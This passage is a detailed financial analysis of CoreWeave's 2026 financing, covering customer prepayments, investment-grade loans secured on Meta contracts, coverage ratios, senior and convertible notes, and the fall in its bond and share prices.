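When a customer pays in advance, CoreWeave records the money as deferred revenue and counts it as revenue only as it provides the service.

Suppose a customer pays $100 million in advance for the last year of a contract. CoreWeave can use the money to buy GPUs now. In the last year, it reports $100 million of revenue but receives no cash, and it still has to pay for power and rent. About $462 million of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, nearly 13%, came from deferred revenue already on its books when the quarter began.

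Prepayments have become a major source of cash for CoreWeave. Its deferred revenue reached $10 billion at the end of September, and Intrator expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, with more than $3 billion of that relating to machines already in operation. Borrowing $9 billion at 7.9% would cost about $710 million a year, so the prepayments save CoreWeave a substantial amount unless it gave discounts in return.

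Intrator presents the prepayments as evidence that CoreWeave can pay for its growth. Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026) reports that Intrator expects customers and hardware partners to supply most of the money CoreWeave needs in 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) also stresses that this money does not count as debt.

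The newsletter Global Data Center Hub called prepayments "capital with conditions" because CoreWeave has to earn the money by delivering on schedule. It also noted that deferred revenue grew by $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than the $2 billion of cash from operations. Without new prepayments, CoreWeave's operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced. That comparison is a little harsh, because unpaid customer bills also rose by $1.7 billion, and CoreWeave should collect most of that later.

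The two views are compatible. A customer that pays early must want the capacity badly, which is a good sign for demand. But early payment also leaves CoreWeave with less money coming in later, when it will still have loans to repay.

The strongest evidence for the critics is that CoreWeave transferred $1.3 billion out of deferred revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.9 billion in the third, about 16% and 20% of the balance at the start of each quarter. When a contract becomes cancellable, as happened before the $1.9 billion transfer, CoreWeave can no longer treat the prepayment as revenue it will earn just as time passes.

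CoreWeave moved the $1.9 billion to customer liabilities, another category of money it owes customers. Such a transfer does not mean that CoreWeave has lost the customer or returned the cash. In the first quarter, its "other current liabilities" rose from $162 million to $1.53 billion, enough to include the $1.3 billion.

The $1.3 billion was no longer in customer liabilities by the end of June, and CoreWeave's published totals suggest it may have moved to deferred revenue. Deferred revenue rose by about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, but Cape Fear Advisors' nine-month total implies that prepayments added only about $800 million to operating cash in that quarter. The difference of $1.4 billion is close to the amount that left customer liabilities.

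One explanation is that the customer and CoreWeave agreed on new terms, the contract became firm again, and CoreWeave moved the money back into deferred revenue. Another is that CoreWeave refunded the money and collected a similar amount from other customers, which could produce much the same totals. It could also have turned the money into a loan from the customer, as it did with a $230 million deposit in early 2025.

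CoreWeave has not named the customers behind either transfer. Meta is not an obvious candidate because it cannot cancel at will under its framework. However, a long delay or an amendment could make part of an order cancellable.

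## The loans secured on Meta's contracts

Customers' prepayments cover only part of the cost of new machines, and CoreWeave borrows most of the rest. Despite its junk rating, CoreWeave has taken out two large investment-grade loans, the March loan and the Dalton loan, both reportedly secured on contracts with Meta. Lenders accept lower interest rates on these loans because repayment depends mainly on whether the machines work and Meta pays, and much less on CoreWeave's other debts.

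### How a junk-rated company borrows at investment grade

CoreWeave first sets up a special-purpose subsidiary to borrow for the project. For the March loan, this was CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. According to CoreWeave's filing, the subsidiary pledged nearly all its assets to the lenders, and its immediate owner pledged the shares in it. If the subsidiary defaults, the share pledge lets the lenders take over the whole subsidiary instead of seizing its servers one by one. They would then control a working data center with a paying customer, which is worth far more than used GPUs.

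Keeping the project in its own company also limits how much a failure of either CoreWeave or the project would harm the other. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its bondholders could claim from the subsidiary only what was left after the project's lenders had been repaid. If the project failed, its lenders could normally recover only what the project owned. CoreWeave's guarantee of the March loan covers only specified "bad acts", which in loans of this kind typically means fraud or improperly taking money out of the project.

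The March loan is a delayed draw term loan (DDTL): the lenders commit the full amount at the start and pay it out in stages. According to *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026), a reading of the credit agreement by the trade newsletter TheEnergyMag, the lenders finance 90% of the cost of the equipment and its installation, plus some fees. A group of GPUs counts toward that cost only after the customer accepts it in writing and the borrower certifies the tests.

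Suppose CoreWeave spends $100 million on a batch of servers for Meta. It can borrow $90 million against them, but only once Meta has agreed that they work. Until then, CoreWeave has to fund them from other sources, such as prepayments, bonds or suppliers willing to wait for payment. Most of the risk of a late or faulty installation therefore stays with CoreWeave.

Once the machines are running, the project pays out the money it receives from Meta in a fixed order. If Meta pays $180 million for a quarter, the first $60 million might go to power, staff and other running costs, the next $100 million to the interest and principal due to the lenders, and the last $20 million to CoreWeave. Running costs come first because Meta would stop paying if the power went off.

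The lenders also get their principal back gradually. The formula for the March loan's fixed interest rate uses an average life of 3.14 years, so the lenders get the average dollar back about halfway through the six-year term. With an ordinary bond, the borrower repays all the principal on the last day and often has to sell a new bond to do it. CoreWeave should have repaid the March loan by the time Meta's payments end, so the lenders don't need to guess what a six-year-old GPU will be worth.

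In 2021, bitcoin mining companies borrowed heavily against specialized mining chips, expecting to repay the loans from the coins they mined. When the price of bitcoin fell in 2022, the chips brought in less income and lost resale value at the same time, and lenders lost money. Income from GPUs and their resale value could also fall together. A long fixed-price contract protects lenders against that as long as CoreWeave delivers and Meta pays.

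### The March loan

The March loan, which CoreWeave calls DDTL 4.0, started with a limit of about $7.5 billion. CoreWeave announced that the limit would rise to $8.5 billion as the equipment reached "stabilization", which presumably means it is running steadily and earning money. CoreWeave has until June 2027 to draw the loan and must repay it by March 31, 2032. It pays a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount.

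Part of the loan has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on overnight loans secured on US government debt. The other part has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, set at 2 points above the yield on US government bonds of similar length. The fully drawn loan would cost about $500 million a year in interest at 5.9%, compared with about $670 million at 7.9%, CoreWeave's average rate across its debts.

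The credit business of the investment firm Blackstone was the lead investor, and banks, asset managers and insurers also took part. The loan's investment-grade ratings attracted lenders that CoreWeave could not easily reach with its own bonds.

CoreWeave had to finance the $21 billion commitment separately from this loan, although it announced the two within ten days of each other. It signed the credit agreement a day before Meta signed the new order, and it described the loan as paying for "previously contracted" services. Bloomberg's figure of at least $19 billion for the Meta contracts behind the loan also makes more sense without the new order, which would have brought the total closer to $35 billion. The loan may pay for the optional capacity if Meta had already exercised its option.

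### The Dalton loan

At the end of November, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG began selling a six-year loan to buy GPUs for Meta's use in Dalton. The planned size had reportedly shrunk from $4.5 billion to $4.3 billion by then. 金融界 reported that CoreWeave and its banks had approached insurers and the managers of collateralized loan obligations, which are funds that buy many loans and pay investors from the proceeds.

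Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, which let the banks improve the terms for CoreWeave.

| | Opening terms | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $4.3 billion | $4.35 billion |
| Interest above the benchmark | 3.25 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Price per dollar of debt | 98.5–99 cents | 98.75 cents |
| Yield | 7.6% or more | Roughly 7.35% or more |

The final yield is an estimate. The final price, 98.75 cents on the dollar, was in the middle of the opening range, so cutting the interest margin by a quarter of a point should have lowered the yield by about as much. At that price, CoreWeave receives about $4.3 billion but has to repay $4.35 billion, a difference of about $54 million.

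The loan comes to about $72,900 for each of the 59,688 GPUs planned for Meta at Dalton, or $5.2 million per rack of 72. This is much more than a bare chip would cost, because it also pays for a share of the rack's other processors, network links and cooling parts. The loan covers more than 90% of the spending, so total spending should be no more than about $81,000 per GPU.

Although Fitch expected to rate the Dalton loan A-, the same level as the March loan's ratings, CoreWeave paid a margin over the benchmark rate that was 0.75 percentage points higher than in March. Investors had grown more nervous about the company, which had already raised $29 billion in the debt markets that year. The lenders may also be taking more risk before the machines work, because their money leaves escrow when CoreWeave buys the GPUs, whereas much of the March loan's money is paid out after the customer accepts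 the machines.

Meta probably does not guarantee the Dalton loan itself, a possibility Cape Fear Advisors had considered. At its final price, the loan yields about 1.5 percentage points more than the 5.85% Meta pays on the five-year notes it sold in November. Investors would be unlikely to demand that much extra if Meta had promised to repay the loan.

金融界 reported that the structure keeps the debt off CoreWeave's balance sheet, but this is doubtful. A company's published accounts normally have to include the debts of any subsidiary it controls, even debts it has not guaranteed. Using a special-purpose borrower limits what the lenders can claim from CoreWeave, but does not by itself keep the debt off its balance sheet.

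### How much revenue a project can lose

Lenders measure their safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio:

**Coverage ratio = (customer payments − running costs) ÷ (interest + principal due)**

In the earlier example, Meta paid $180 million and running costs were $60 million, which left $120 million. The lenders were due $100 million, so the ratio is 120 ÷ 100, or 1.20. At 1.00, the project would have just enough to make its debt payments, with nothing left for CoreWeave.

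CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for a different loan, DDTL 5.0, defines available cash as money the project has received from customers under their contracts, plus receipts from certain hedges. The definition excludes loans, money from shareholders, and unpaid bills, even if the customer is certain to pay.

TheEnergyMag found that the March loan requires a projected ratio of about 1.20 before CoreWeave can borrow more. The actual ratio must then stay at or above 1.15, starting no later than July 2027, which gives CoreWeave time to get the machines running.

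Fitch calculated a ratio of 1.17 for Dalton under stress, meaning in a forecast with worse results than expected. The next table shows how much revenue the example project could lose at each ratio before missing a payment, if its running costs stayed at $60 million and debt payments at $100 million.

| Coverage ratio | Customer payments | Left after debt payments | Revenue it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
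| 1.35 | $195 million | $35 million | 18% |
| 1.20 | $180 million | $20 million | 11% |
| 1.17 | $177 million | $17 million | 10% |
| 1.15 | $175 million | $15 million | 9% |

Losing 11% of annual revenue is equivalent to every machine standing idle for about 40 days while Meta pays nothing. That would be a long outage for a data center but a short construction delay, so the margin looks thin until the machines are running and comfortable afterward.

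Fitch's ratio of 1.17 is better than it looks because the stress forecast already includes some bad results. In the example, revenue could fall by another 10%. Lenders apply a 1.20 borrowing test to the results they expect, so a project with a stressed ratio below 1.20 has not necessarily failed it.

The borrowing test also determines the size of a loan. Lenders estimate the cash left after running costs in each period and divide it by 1.20 to get the largest payment they will allow. They then lend the amount those payments can repay with interest. For a project with $120 million left each quarter, the largest payment is $100 million. With a test of 1.35, the limit would be $89 million and the loan would be about 11% smaller.

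The same method gives a rough idea of what Meta must be paying at Dalton. If CoreWeave repays the $4.35 billion in equal monthly installments over the 5.4-year contract at 7% interest, it would owe about $970 million a year. To meet a ratio of 1.20, it would need $1.16 billion a year after running costs. If the machines use all 145 megawatts available in December, and each megawatt costs about $4 million a year to run, Meta has to pay at least $1.7 billion a year, or $9.4 billion over the contract.

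On those figures, the loan equals about 46% of the contract's value. The March loan equals about 45% of the $19 billion in Meta contracts that reportedly back it. The similar ratios suggest the estimate is reasonable, although running costs at Dalton could be quite different.

These figures also suggest that Dalton serves Meta's new order, although the type of chip and the power already available pointed to the option on an earlier order. A six-year loan sold in December 2026 should mature around December 2032, close to the new order's end on December 20 of that year. The optional capacity ends eight months earlier, and lenders who depend on Meta's payments would not want to wait that long after the payments end for the rest of their money. The option also looks too small. It was probably worth around $5 billion, while the Dalton contract would need to bring in more than $6 billion just to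 cover the debt payments with the usual margin.

If Dalton serves the new order, its 5.4-year contract would start around July 2027. The site could be in use before then, because the March loan also finances equipment there, according to Proximo. The September 2025 order is the least likely match for the Dalton loan, since it ends a year before the loan should mature. The Dalton loan therefore probably finances part of the $21 billion commitment, through either the new order or the option.

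### When something goes wrong

**Late delivery.** While CoreWeave waits for Meta's first payments at Dalton, 7% interest on the full $4.35 billion comes to about $25 million a month, less whatever the escrow account earns. The lenders can recover money still in escrow fairly easily, but they are more exposed once CoreWeave has spent it on GPUs for an unfinished hall. The GPUs will arrive in three batches, so a problem with the first should show up before all the money is spent.

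Long outages can reduce Meta's payments. The lenders' first protection is the coverage margin. If it becomes too small, a cash trap stops the project from paying money out to CoreWeave. In the example, CoreWeave normally receives $20 million a quarter. If revenue fell by $10 million, the project could still pay the lenders in full, but a cash trap could hold back the remaining $10 million as a reserve against further losses.

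A project can also fall into a cash trap before it loses any revenue. Under the March loan, the triggers include CoreWeave's bankruptcy and a serious breach that creates a right to terminate the customer contract. Cape Fear Advisors found the breach trigger in several of CoreWeave's other loans. By late November 2026, CoreWeave had disclosed no cash traps.

The cash traps protect each project's lenders but could make a crisis at CoreWeave worse. A fault in software that CoreWeave uses everywhere might interrupt several projects at once and stop their cash from reaching the company while it still had rent and interest to pay. CoreWeave would then have less money to fix the fault.

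**Broken chips.** Individual GPUs fail regularly, and the operator has to repair or replace them. If 2% of the machines were out of service and Meta reduced its payments in proportion, the project could easily absorb the loss. A design fault would be more serious because all 59,688 GPUs at Dalton are the same model. A supplier's warranty might pay for replacement parts, but the project could still lose months of revenue while waiting for them.

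**Higher running costs.** At a ratio of 1.20, running costs in the example would have to rise by a third, from $60 million to $80 million, to use up the margin. Electricity is one of the largest and least predictable costs, so the March loan requires hedges or other arrangements that stabilize power prices.

An amendment to Meta's order could leave the lenders with less income than expected. One of CoreWeave's older loans, DDTL 2.1, has a safeguard that applies if an amendment reduces the contract's value by 3% or more. The March loan treats certain serious problems with important contracts as a default, which would normally let the lenders demand early repayment.

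If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the project should keep its machines and contract, but someone would still have to run the data center. The usual solution is a replacement operator, which takes over the work so that the customer keeps paying. TheEnergyMag reported that the March loan requires every GPU to be at an approved site that the lenders have a contractual right to access, so they would at least know where the machines were and could reach them.

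A handover would still be difficult. The replacement would need staff who understood the cooling system and the network, and either CoreWeave's software or a substitute. It would also need the landlord's cooperation and perhaps Meta's consent. In practice, the borrower depends on CoreWeave for almost everything, though it is legally independent from the start.

Meta has to keep paying for the chips even if they become outdated, so obsolescence endangers the lenders mainly if the contract ends early and they need to sell the machines to recover the debt. With equal monthly installments, CoreWeave would still owe about $2.1 billion on the Dalton loan after three years of repayments, or $36,000 per GPU. The lenders would have to sell the equipment for about 44% of its original cost to recover that amount.

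They could try to rent out the machines instead. On the same assumptions, new customers would have to pay about $3 per GPU per hour, day and night, to cover the running costs and debt payments. Such customers might be easy to find in a shortage like the one in 2026. But the contract is most likely to fail if demand for AI computing collapses, which would reduce the chips' value and give Meta the strongest reason to look for a way out.

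### What Meta's credit is worth

Two junk-rated loans from the same year show how much CoreWeave gains from having Meta as the customer. CoreWeave (2026) announced in May that DDTL 5.0 would pay for equipment for two large customers rated below investment grade. DDTL 5.5 followed in August and finances shorter contracts with several customers. These include Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

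| | March loan | DDTL 5.0 | DDTL 5.5 | Dalton loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month in 2026 | March | May | August | December |
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $4.35 billion |
| Ratings | A3 / A (low) | Ba2 / BB+ | Ba2 / BB+ | A- expected |
| Interest above the benchmark | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points | 3 points |

The best comparison is between the March loan and DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave signed less than two months apart. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, noted that they had the same lead banks and basic design but interest margins 2.25 points apart. One important difference in design is that CoreWeave guaranteed DDTL 5.0 in full, while its guarantee of the March loan covers only bad acts. DDTL 5.0 also requires a coverage ratio of 1.35, compared with 1.15 for the March loan.

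The lenders to DDTL 5.0 had a larger safety margin and CoreWeave's repayment guarantee, but they still charged twice the spread over the benchmark rate because the customers were less creditworthy and CoreWeave itself was junk-rated.

The 2.25-point difference saves about $190 million a year in interest on a fully drawn loan of $8.5 billion, or about $600 million over an average life of 3.14 years. That is 3% of the $19 billion in Meta contracts behind the March loan. CoreWeave could offer Meta a discount of about that size and be no worse off than with customers like those behind DDTL 5.0. The lower coverage requirement also helps, since the same cash can support about 17% more in debt payments at 1.15 than at 1.35.

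DDTL 5.5 gives some idea of what lenders charge when a contract ends before the debt does. CoreWeave said the loan runs for five years, while the customer contracts behind it last about three on average, so the lenders are relying on those customers to renew or on others to replace them. They charged one point more than on DDTL 5.0, although part of the increase probably came from a weaker market.

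CoreWeave described DDTL 5.5 as "meaningfully oversubscribed", but by then the terms had become much more generous to investors. The banks first offered the loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate and a price of 99 cents on the dollar. They later discussed a margin of up to 5.5 points and a price of 97 cents. The orders for the Dalton loan are better evidence of demand, because CoreWeave reduced the interest rate during the sale.

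CoreWeave's managers see investment-grade loans like these as a way to keep borrowing when investors are nervous, according to 金融界. This works only while the company has contracts with customers as creditworthy as Meta. Each new loan also gives one group of lenders first claim on a good contract, so holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds have to rely on whatever cash the projects have left.

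## The bonds and convertible notes sold alongside the deal

On April 9, the day it announced the Meta deal, CoreWeave offered senior notes and convertible notes, and it found enough buyers to enlarge both offerings. Within two weeks it had also sold a second batch of the senior notes and about $1 billion of new shares, raising about $7.8 billion in all before fees.

| Completed | What CoreWeave sold | Amount |
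|---|---|---|
| April 14 | 9.75% senior notes due October 1, 2031 | $1.75 billion |
| From April 14 | 1.75% convertible notes due 2032 | $4 billion |
| April 15 | 9,174,311 new shares, bought by Jane Street | About $1 billion |
| April 21 | More of the 9.75% senior notes | $1 billion |

Together with the March loan of up to $8.5 billion, CoreWeave arranged more than $16 billion in just over three weeks.

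### The senior notes

On April 9, CoreWeave planned to sell $1.25 billion of senior notes. Later that day, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it had sold $1.75 billion at face value. A week later, it sold another $1 billion of the same notes at 102 cents per dollar of face value. A buyer who paid that price and kept the notes until 2031 would earn about 9.3% a year, slightly less than a buyer on April 9.

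CoreWeave pays about $268 million a year in interest on the $2.75 billion of notes, in two installments on April 1 and October 1. It repays none of the principal until the notes mature.

CoreWeave's filing on the second batch lists the main protections for holders. If CoreWeave repays the notes before October 2028, it generally has to add a premium to make up for lost interest. It may repay up to 40% of them early with money from selling shares, on terms fixed in advance. After certain kinds of takeover, holders can make CoreWeave buy the notes back at 101 cents on the dollar.

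The notes also limit how much CoreWeave can borrow, pledge to other lenders or pay out to shareholders, but important exceptions leave the company considerable freedom in practice. Its total debt more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the new loans gave other lenders first claim on customer contracts.

### Whether the money was for Meta

CoreWeave said it would use the proceeds of the senior notes for "general corporate purposes", including repaying debt. It can therefore spend the money on almost anything, including equipment for Meta, rent, or interest on older loans. CoreWeave does not have to spend any of it on Meta's order, and noteholders have no special claim on what Meta pays.

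The shared announcement date is weak evidence of a closer link between the order and the financing. Meta had signed the order on March 31, and a company that sells securities while withholding important news from buyers risks lawsuits. CoreWeave therefore had good reason to disclose the order before it took investors' money, however it planned to spend it. A $21 billion contract with a creditworthy customer also made the notes easier to sell.

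Still, some of the money may well go toward Meta's machines. If CoreWeave finances the new Meta order on the same terms as the March loan, it will have to find 10% of the equipment's cost elsewhere, or roughly $0.7 billion to $1 billion based on the earlier estimates. It will also need money for machines Meta hasn't yet approved. Unsecured notes can pay for both, because their holders don't require a finished data center first.

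### How the convertible notes work

CoreWeave first offered $3 billion of convertible notes. It then enlarged the sale to $3.5 billion and gave the banks that bought the notes an option to buy another $500 million (CoreWeave, 2026). The banks used the whole option, which brought the total to $4 billion, according to *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering*, a notice from CoreWeave's law firm, Davis Polk.

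Holders can exchange the convertible notes for shares at a fixed price, called the conversion price. Because this right is valuable, investors accept a much lower interest rate. CoreWeave pays 1.75% on the $4 billion of convertible notes, or $70 million a year. At the 9.75% rate it pays on the senior notes, the interest would be $390 million a year.

This example uses the issue's actual interest rate and size but invented share prices. Suppose CoreWeave's shares trade at $100 when it sells the notes and the conversion price is $125. Each $1,000 note then converts into eight shares.

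| Share price when the notes mature | Value of eight shares | What the holder receives for a $1,000 note |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (halved) | $400 | $1,000 in repayment |
| $100 (unchanged) | $800 | $1,000 in repayment |
| $200 (doubled) | $1,600 | $1,600 in shares or cash |

The holder also collects $17.50 in interest a year. Someone who put $1,000 into the shares instead would have $2,000 if the price doubled and $500 if it halved. The convertible holder gives up part of the gain in return for a promise of repayment.

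A senior note would pay $97.50 a year on $1,000, or $80 more than the convertible. The difference adds up to $480 over six years, so in this example the share price would have to reach about $185 before the convertible became the better investment.

Shareholders bear the cost of conversion if the company does well. At $125 a share, $4 billion of notes converts into 32 million shares, nearly 6% of the roughly 560 million that CoreWeave had in the third quarter. If the market price were $200, CoreWeave would settle a $4 billion debt with $6.4 billion of shares, and the $2.4 billion difference would come out of the value of other shareholders' stock.

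CoreWeave reduced this cost with capped calls, which are options on its own shares that it buys from banks. If the cap in the example were $200, the banks would pay CoreWeave the difference between $125 and the market price, up to $75 a share. At a share price of $200, they would pay $2.4 billion, covering the whole cost to shareholders. At $250, the noteholders would gain $4 billion but the banks would still pay only $2.4 billion, leaving shareholders $1.6 billion worse off. If the share price stays below the conversion price, CoreWeave loses what it paid for the capped calls.

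By December 3, CoreWeave's shares had fallen to a close of $54.62, according to 金融界, almost certainly far below the conversion price. Unless they recover, the company will have to repay $4 billion in cash in 2032.

The holder's protection against a falling share price is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the $1,000 repayment depends on CoreWeave being able to pay. At a yield of 17.9%, a 1.75% bond with five and a half years left and no conversion right would be worth about 46 cents on the dollar. The conversion right adds to that value, but it adds less as the shares fall.

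### Jane Street's $1 billion of shares

CoreWeave sold the new shares to Jane Street, one of its customers, on April 15 at $109 each. The sale gave the trading firm "piggyback" rights, which generally let an investor add its shares to a public sale that the company is already registering.

The share sale was the safest funding CoreWeave raised that month, because the company never has to repay the money or pay interest on it. The sale also helped the noteholders, because shareholders absorb losses first. In exchange, existing shareholders gave up a little under 2% of the company.

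If Jane Street kept all the shares, they were worth about $501 million at the close on December 3, half what it paid. Its actual loss could be much smaller, because a trading firm can easily hedge a holding like this or sell part of it.

### Why the noteholders are paid after the project lenders

The senior notes and convertible notes are debts of CoreWeave itself, so their holders depend on the cash that each project has left after paying its own lenders. Lawyers call this structural subordination. The notes are "senior" only to CoreWeave's other unsecured debts and its shares.

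In the earlier example, $20 million of the customer's $180 million payment reached CoreWeave. If that payment fell by $10 million, or less than 6%, the cash that could support the notes would halve, even without a cash trap.

The subsidiaries that guarantee CoreWeave's revolving credit facility, a bank loan it can draw and repay as needed, also guarantee the senior notes. This gives noteholders a direct claim on those subsidiaries. A special-purpose borrower would not normally guarantee the notes, because its lenders don't want other creditors claiming the same assets.

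But the project lenders can often claim against CoreWeave. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave guarantees all its filed project loans except the March loan and part of one other. If a project with a full guarantee failed owing $3 billion, and its lenders recovered $2.4 billion from the machines and the contract, they could claim the remaining $600 million from CoreWeave alongside the noteholders.

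If CoreWeave had $4 billion of assets left and $16 billion of unsecured debt, each unsecured creditor would get back 25 cents on the dollar. The extra $600 million claim would reduce that to 24 cents. Five failures that each added a claim of that size would reduce it to 21 cents, and a collapse in demand for AI computing could easily cause several at once.

Market prices in October reflected this ranking. According to *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026), the 9.75% notes fell to about 79 cents on the dollar, while dealers quoted the March loan at 98.5 to 99.5 cents. Even DDTL 5.5, a junk-rated loan backed by shorter contracts, was at about 98 cents. The gap of nearly 20 cents is partly because the loans' floating interest rates and gradual repayment make their prices steadier, but mostly because investors expected the secured lenders to be repaid even if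 the noteholders were not.

The repayment schedule also favors the project lenders. The senior notes mature in October 2031, six months before the final payment on the March loan and more than a year before Meta's new order ends. CoreWeave will have to repay the notes while Meta's payments are still going to the project lenders first, so it will probably need to borrow again or use cash from elsewhere.

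### Keeping the different notes apart

CoreWeave has sold several issues of unsecured notes with similar interest rates and maturities, and news reports often call them "CoreWeave's bonds". The table shows the issues from July 2025 to September 2026 that are easiest to confuse. The details come from ROI-NJ's *CoreWeave announces closing of $1.75 billion of senior notes offering* (2025) for the 9% notes, CoreWeave (2026) for the two issues of June 2026, and Burns for the September convertible.

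| Notes | Amount | Sold | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% senior notes | $1.75 billion | July 2025 | February 1, 2031 |
| **9.75% senior notes** | **$2.75 billion** | **April 2026** | **October 1, 2031** |
| 1.75% convertible notes | $4 billion | April 2026 | 2032 |
| 9.625% senior notes | $1.25 billion | June 2026 | July 15, 2032 |
| 8.5% senior notes in euros | €2 billion | June 2026 | July 15, 2032 |
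| 2.875% convertible notes | $4.2 billion | September 2026 | 2033 |

The 9.75% notes that CoreWeave sold with the Meta deal mature in 2031, as do its 9% notes. On November 25, the 9.75% notes yielded 17.9%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and the 9% notes yielded about 18%, according to Ehsan (2026) in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*.

### The fall in the 9.75% notes

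The 9.75% notes lost more than a quarter of their April price by late November, as investors turned against AI-related debt.

| Date in 2026 | Price per dollar of face value | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | 100 cents | 9.75% |
| April 16 | 102 cents | About 9.3% |
| October 20 | 79.25 cents | About 16% |
| November 25 | Near 74 cents | 17.9% |

The bonds' yield briefly topped 16% in mid-October, according to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). On October 19 their price recovered to about 83 cents on the dollar after Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave's shares, but it fell again the next day.

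The fall did not change the interest CoreWeave pays on these notes, but borrowing another $2.75 billion at 17.9% would cost it about $490 million a year, $224 million more than these notes do.

### How a price near 74 gives a yield of 17.9%

Someone who bought $1,000 of the notes on November 25, 2026, would receive ten interest payments of $48.75, starting on April 1, 2027, and $1,000 in principal on October 1, 2031.

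Dividing the yearly interest of $97.50 by a price of $740 gives 13.2%. This leaves out the $260 gain when CoreWeave repays the full $1,000. Spread evenly over the remaining time, the gain is about $54 a year, or another 7.2% of the price. Adding the two gives 20.4%, which is too high because the buyer receives none of the gain until 2031.

The yield takes the waiting into account. It is the single interest rate at which all the future payments, reduced for the time the buyer has to wait for them, add up to what the buyer pays today. For a bond that pays interest twice a year, with *y* as the yearly yield:

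**Price + interest since the last payment = sum of each payment ÷ (1 + y/2)ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of half-years until the payment. On November 25, the first payment was 0.7 half-years away and the last was 9.7. With *y* at 17.9%, the calculation for a $1,000 note is:

| | Value on November 25 |
|---|---|
| Ten interest payments of $48.75 | $322 |
| Repayment of $1,000 in October 2031 | $435 |
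| Total | $757 |
| Less interest already built up since October 1 | −$15 |
| Price | $742 |

A price of exactly 74 cents would give a yield of about 18%. The 17.9% is therefore consistent with a price just above 74.

The buyer earns 17.9% only if CoreWeave makes every payment. Ehsan reported that prices for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. A separate measure, based on an annual insurance cost of 13.14% of the debt, implied a 68% chance.

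Those probabilities depend heavily on how much creditors would lose in a default. If they would lose 60%, a common assumption, an insurance cost of 13.14% implies that about 22% of such companies default each year and about 67% within five years. If they would lose 80%, the same cost implies a five-year chance of about 56%. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking on the risk, so the real chance of default was probably lower than either figure, but still too high to treat the 17.9% as an expected return.

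### The recovery in December

CoreWeave's bonds and shares both rose in the first days of December. Its 9.625% notes due in 2032 traded at 79.25 cents on the dollar on December 3, up from a low of 71.75 cents the week before, 金融界 reported. Their yield fell from about 17.7% to 15.2%.

The 9.75% notes due in 2031 probably recovered too, because the two issues have the same kind of claim on CoreWeave and had moved together in October. At a similar yield, they would have traded a little above 80 cents. The 2032 notes' December price of 79.25 happens to equal the 2031 notes' October low, so the two are easy to mix up.

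The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years also fell by more than two percentage points that week but remained more than double its June level.

### CoreWeave stops selling unsecured debt

On November 10, Agrawal told analysts that CoreWeave did not intend to sell more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 "at current yields". Its bonds were then yielding about 15%. Dina reported that Agrawal also projected less than $5 billion of new parent-company debt over the same period.

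The two statements leave CoreWeave free to sell ordinary notes again if yields fall far enough. It might also sell more convertible notes, which have much lower interest rates but are also unsecured debts of the parent. The September convertible pays 2.875%, compared with 1.75% on the April issue, so this borrowing had become more expensive too.

The statement should reassure existing noteholders a little, since fewer new creditors would share their claim on CoreWeave. But it also pushes the company toward secured loans, which rank ahead of the notes.

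CoreWeave could instead have used its cash to buy back notes at a discount. In early November, $82 million would have retired roughly $100 million of the 9.75% notes and saved $9.75 million of interest a year. When CNBC asked Intrator why CoreWeave wasn't doing this, he answered, "I can deploy the capital at a higher rate of return" (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave CEO says he can beat 15% bond yields*, 2026).

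He may be right about new contracts but not about Meta's. On the earlier estimates, equipment for the $21 billion commitment would return about 39% a year before tax at November's prices. At the lower price implied by the March loan, which is probably closer to what Meta agreed to, it would return about 15%, no better than buying back the notes. But CoreWeave can't simply buy back notes instead, because it has already promised Meta the machines.

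CoreWeave's other option is to sell shares. George Schultze, who runs an investment firm specializing in distressed debt, told Burns that the company would need equity because lenders do not want to keep funding its plans forever. Yang, the Morningstar analyst, also saw shares or convertible notes as the natural choice once bond yields had risen so much.

CoreWeave had already set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them at the December 3 price would raise about $1.9 billion, while analysts expected the company to use more than $27 billion of cash in 2027. At the $109 a share that Jane Street paid in April, they would have raised $3.8 billion.

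## How investors judged the deal and the fear of an AI bubble

The Meta deal caused very little of the later movement in CoreWeave's share price, which closed at $92 on the day of the announcement, rose to almost $138 within a month, and had fallen to $54.62 by December 3.

### The share price from April to December

| Date in 2026 | Closing price | News around that date |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | $88.90 | The day before the announcement |
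| April 9 | $92.00 | CoreWeave announces the Meta deal and offers new notes |
| April 10 | $102 | CoreWeave announces a contract with Anthropic |
| May 6 | $137.98 | Highest close of the year |
| May 8 | $114.15 | First trading day after the first-quarter results |
| July 2 | About $82 | Press reports say Meta plans to sell computing capacity |
| October 16 | About $61 | End of a week in which the shares fell 25% |
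| November 12 | $56.60 | Two days after the third-quarter results |
| November 25 | $42.57 | The shares touch $37.40 during the day |
| December 3 | $54.62 | Investors have bought the Dalton loan |
| December 4 | About $48 | AI-related shares fall sharply |

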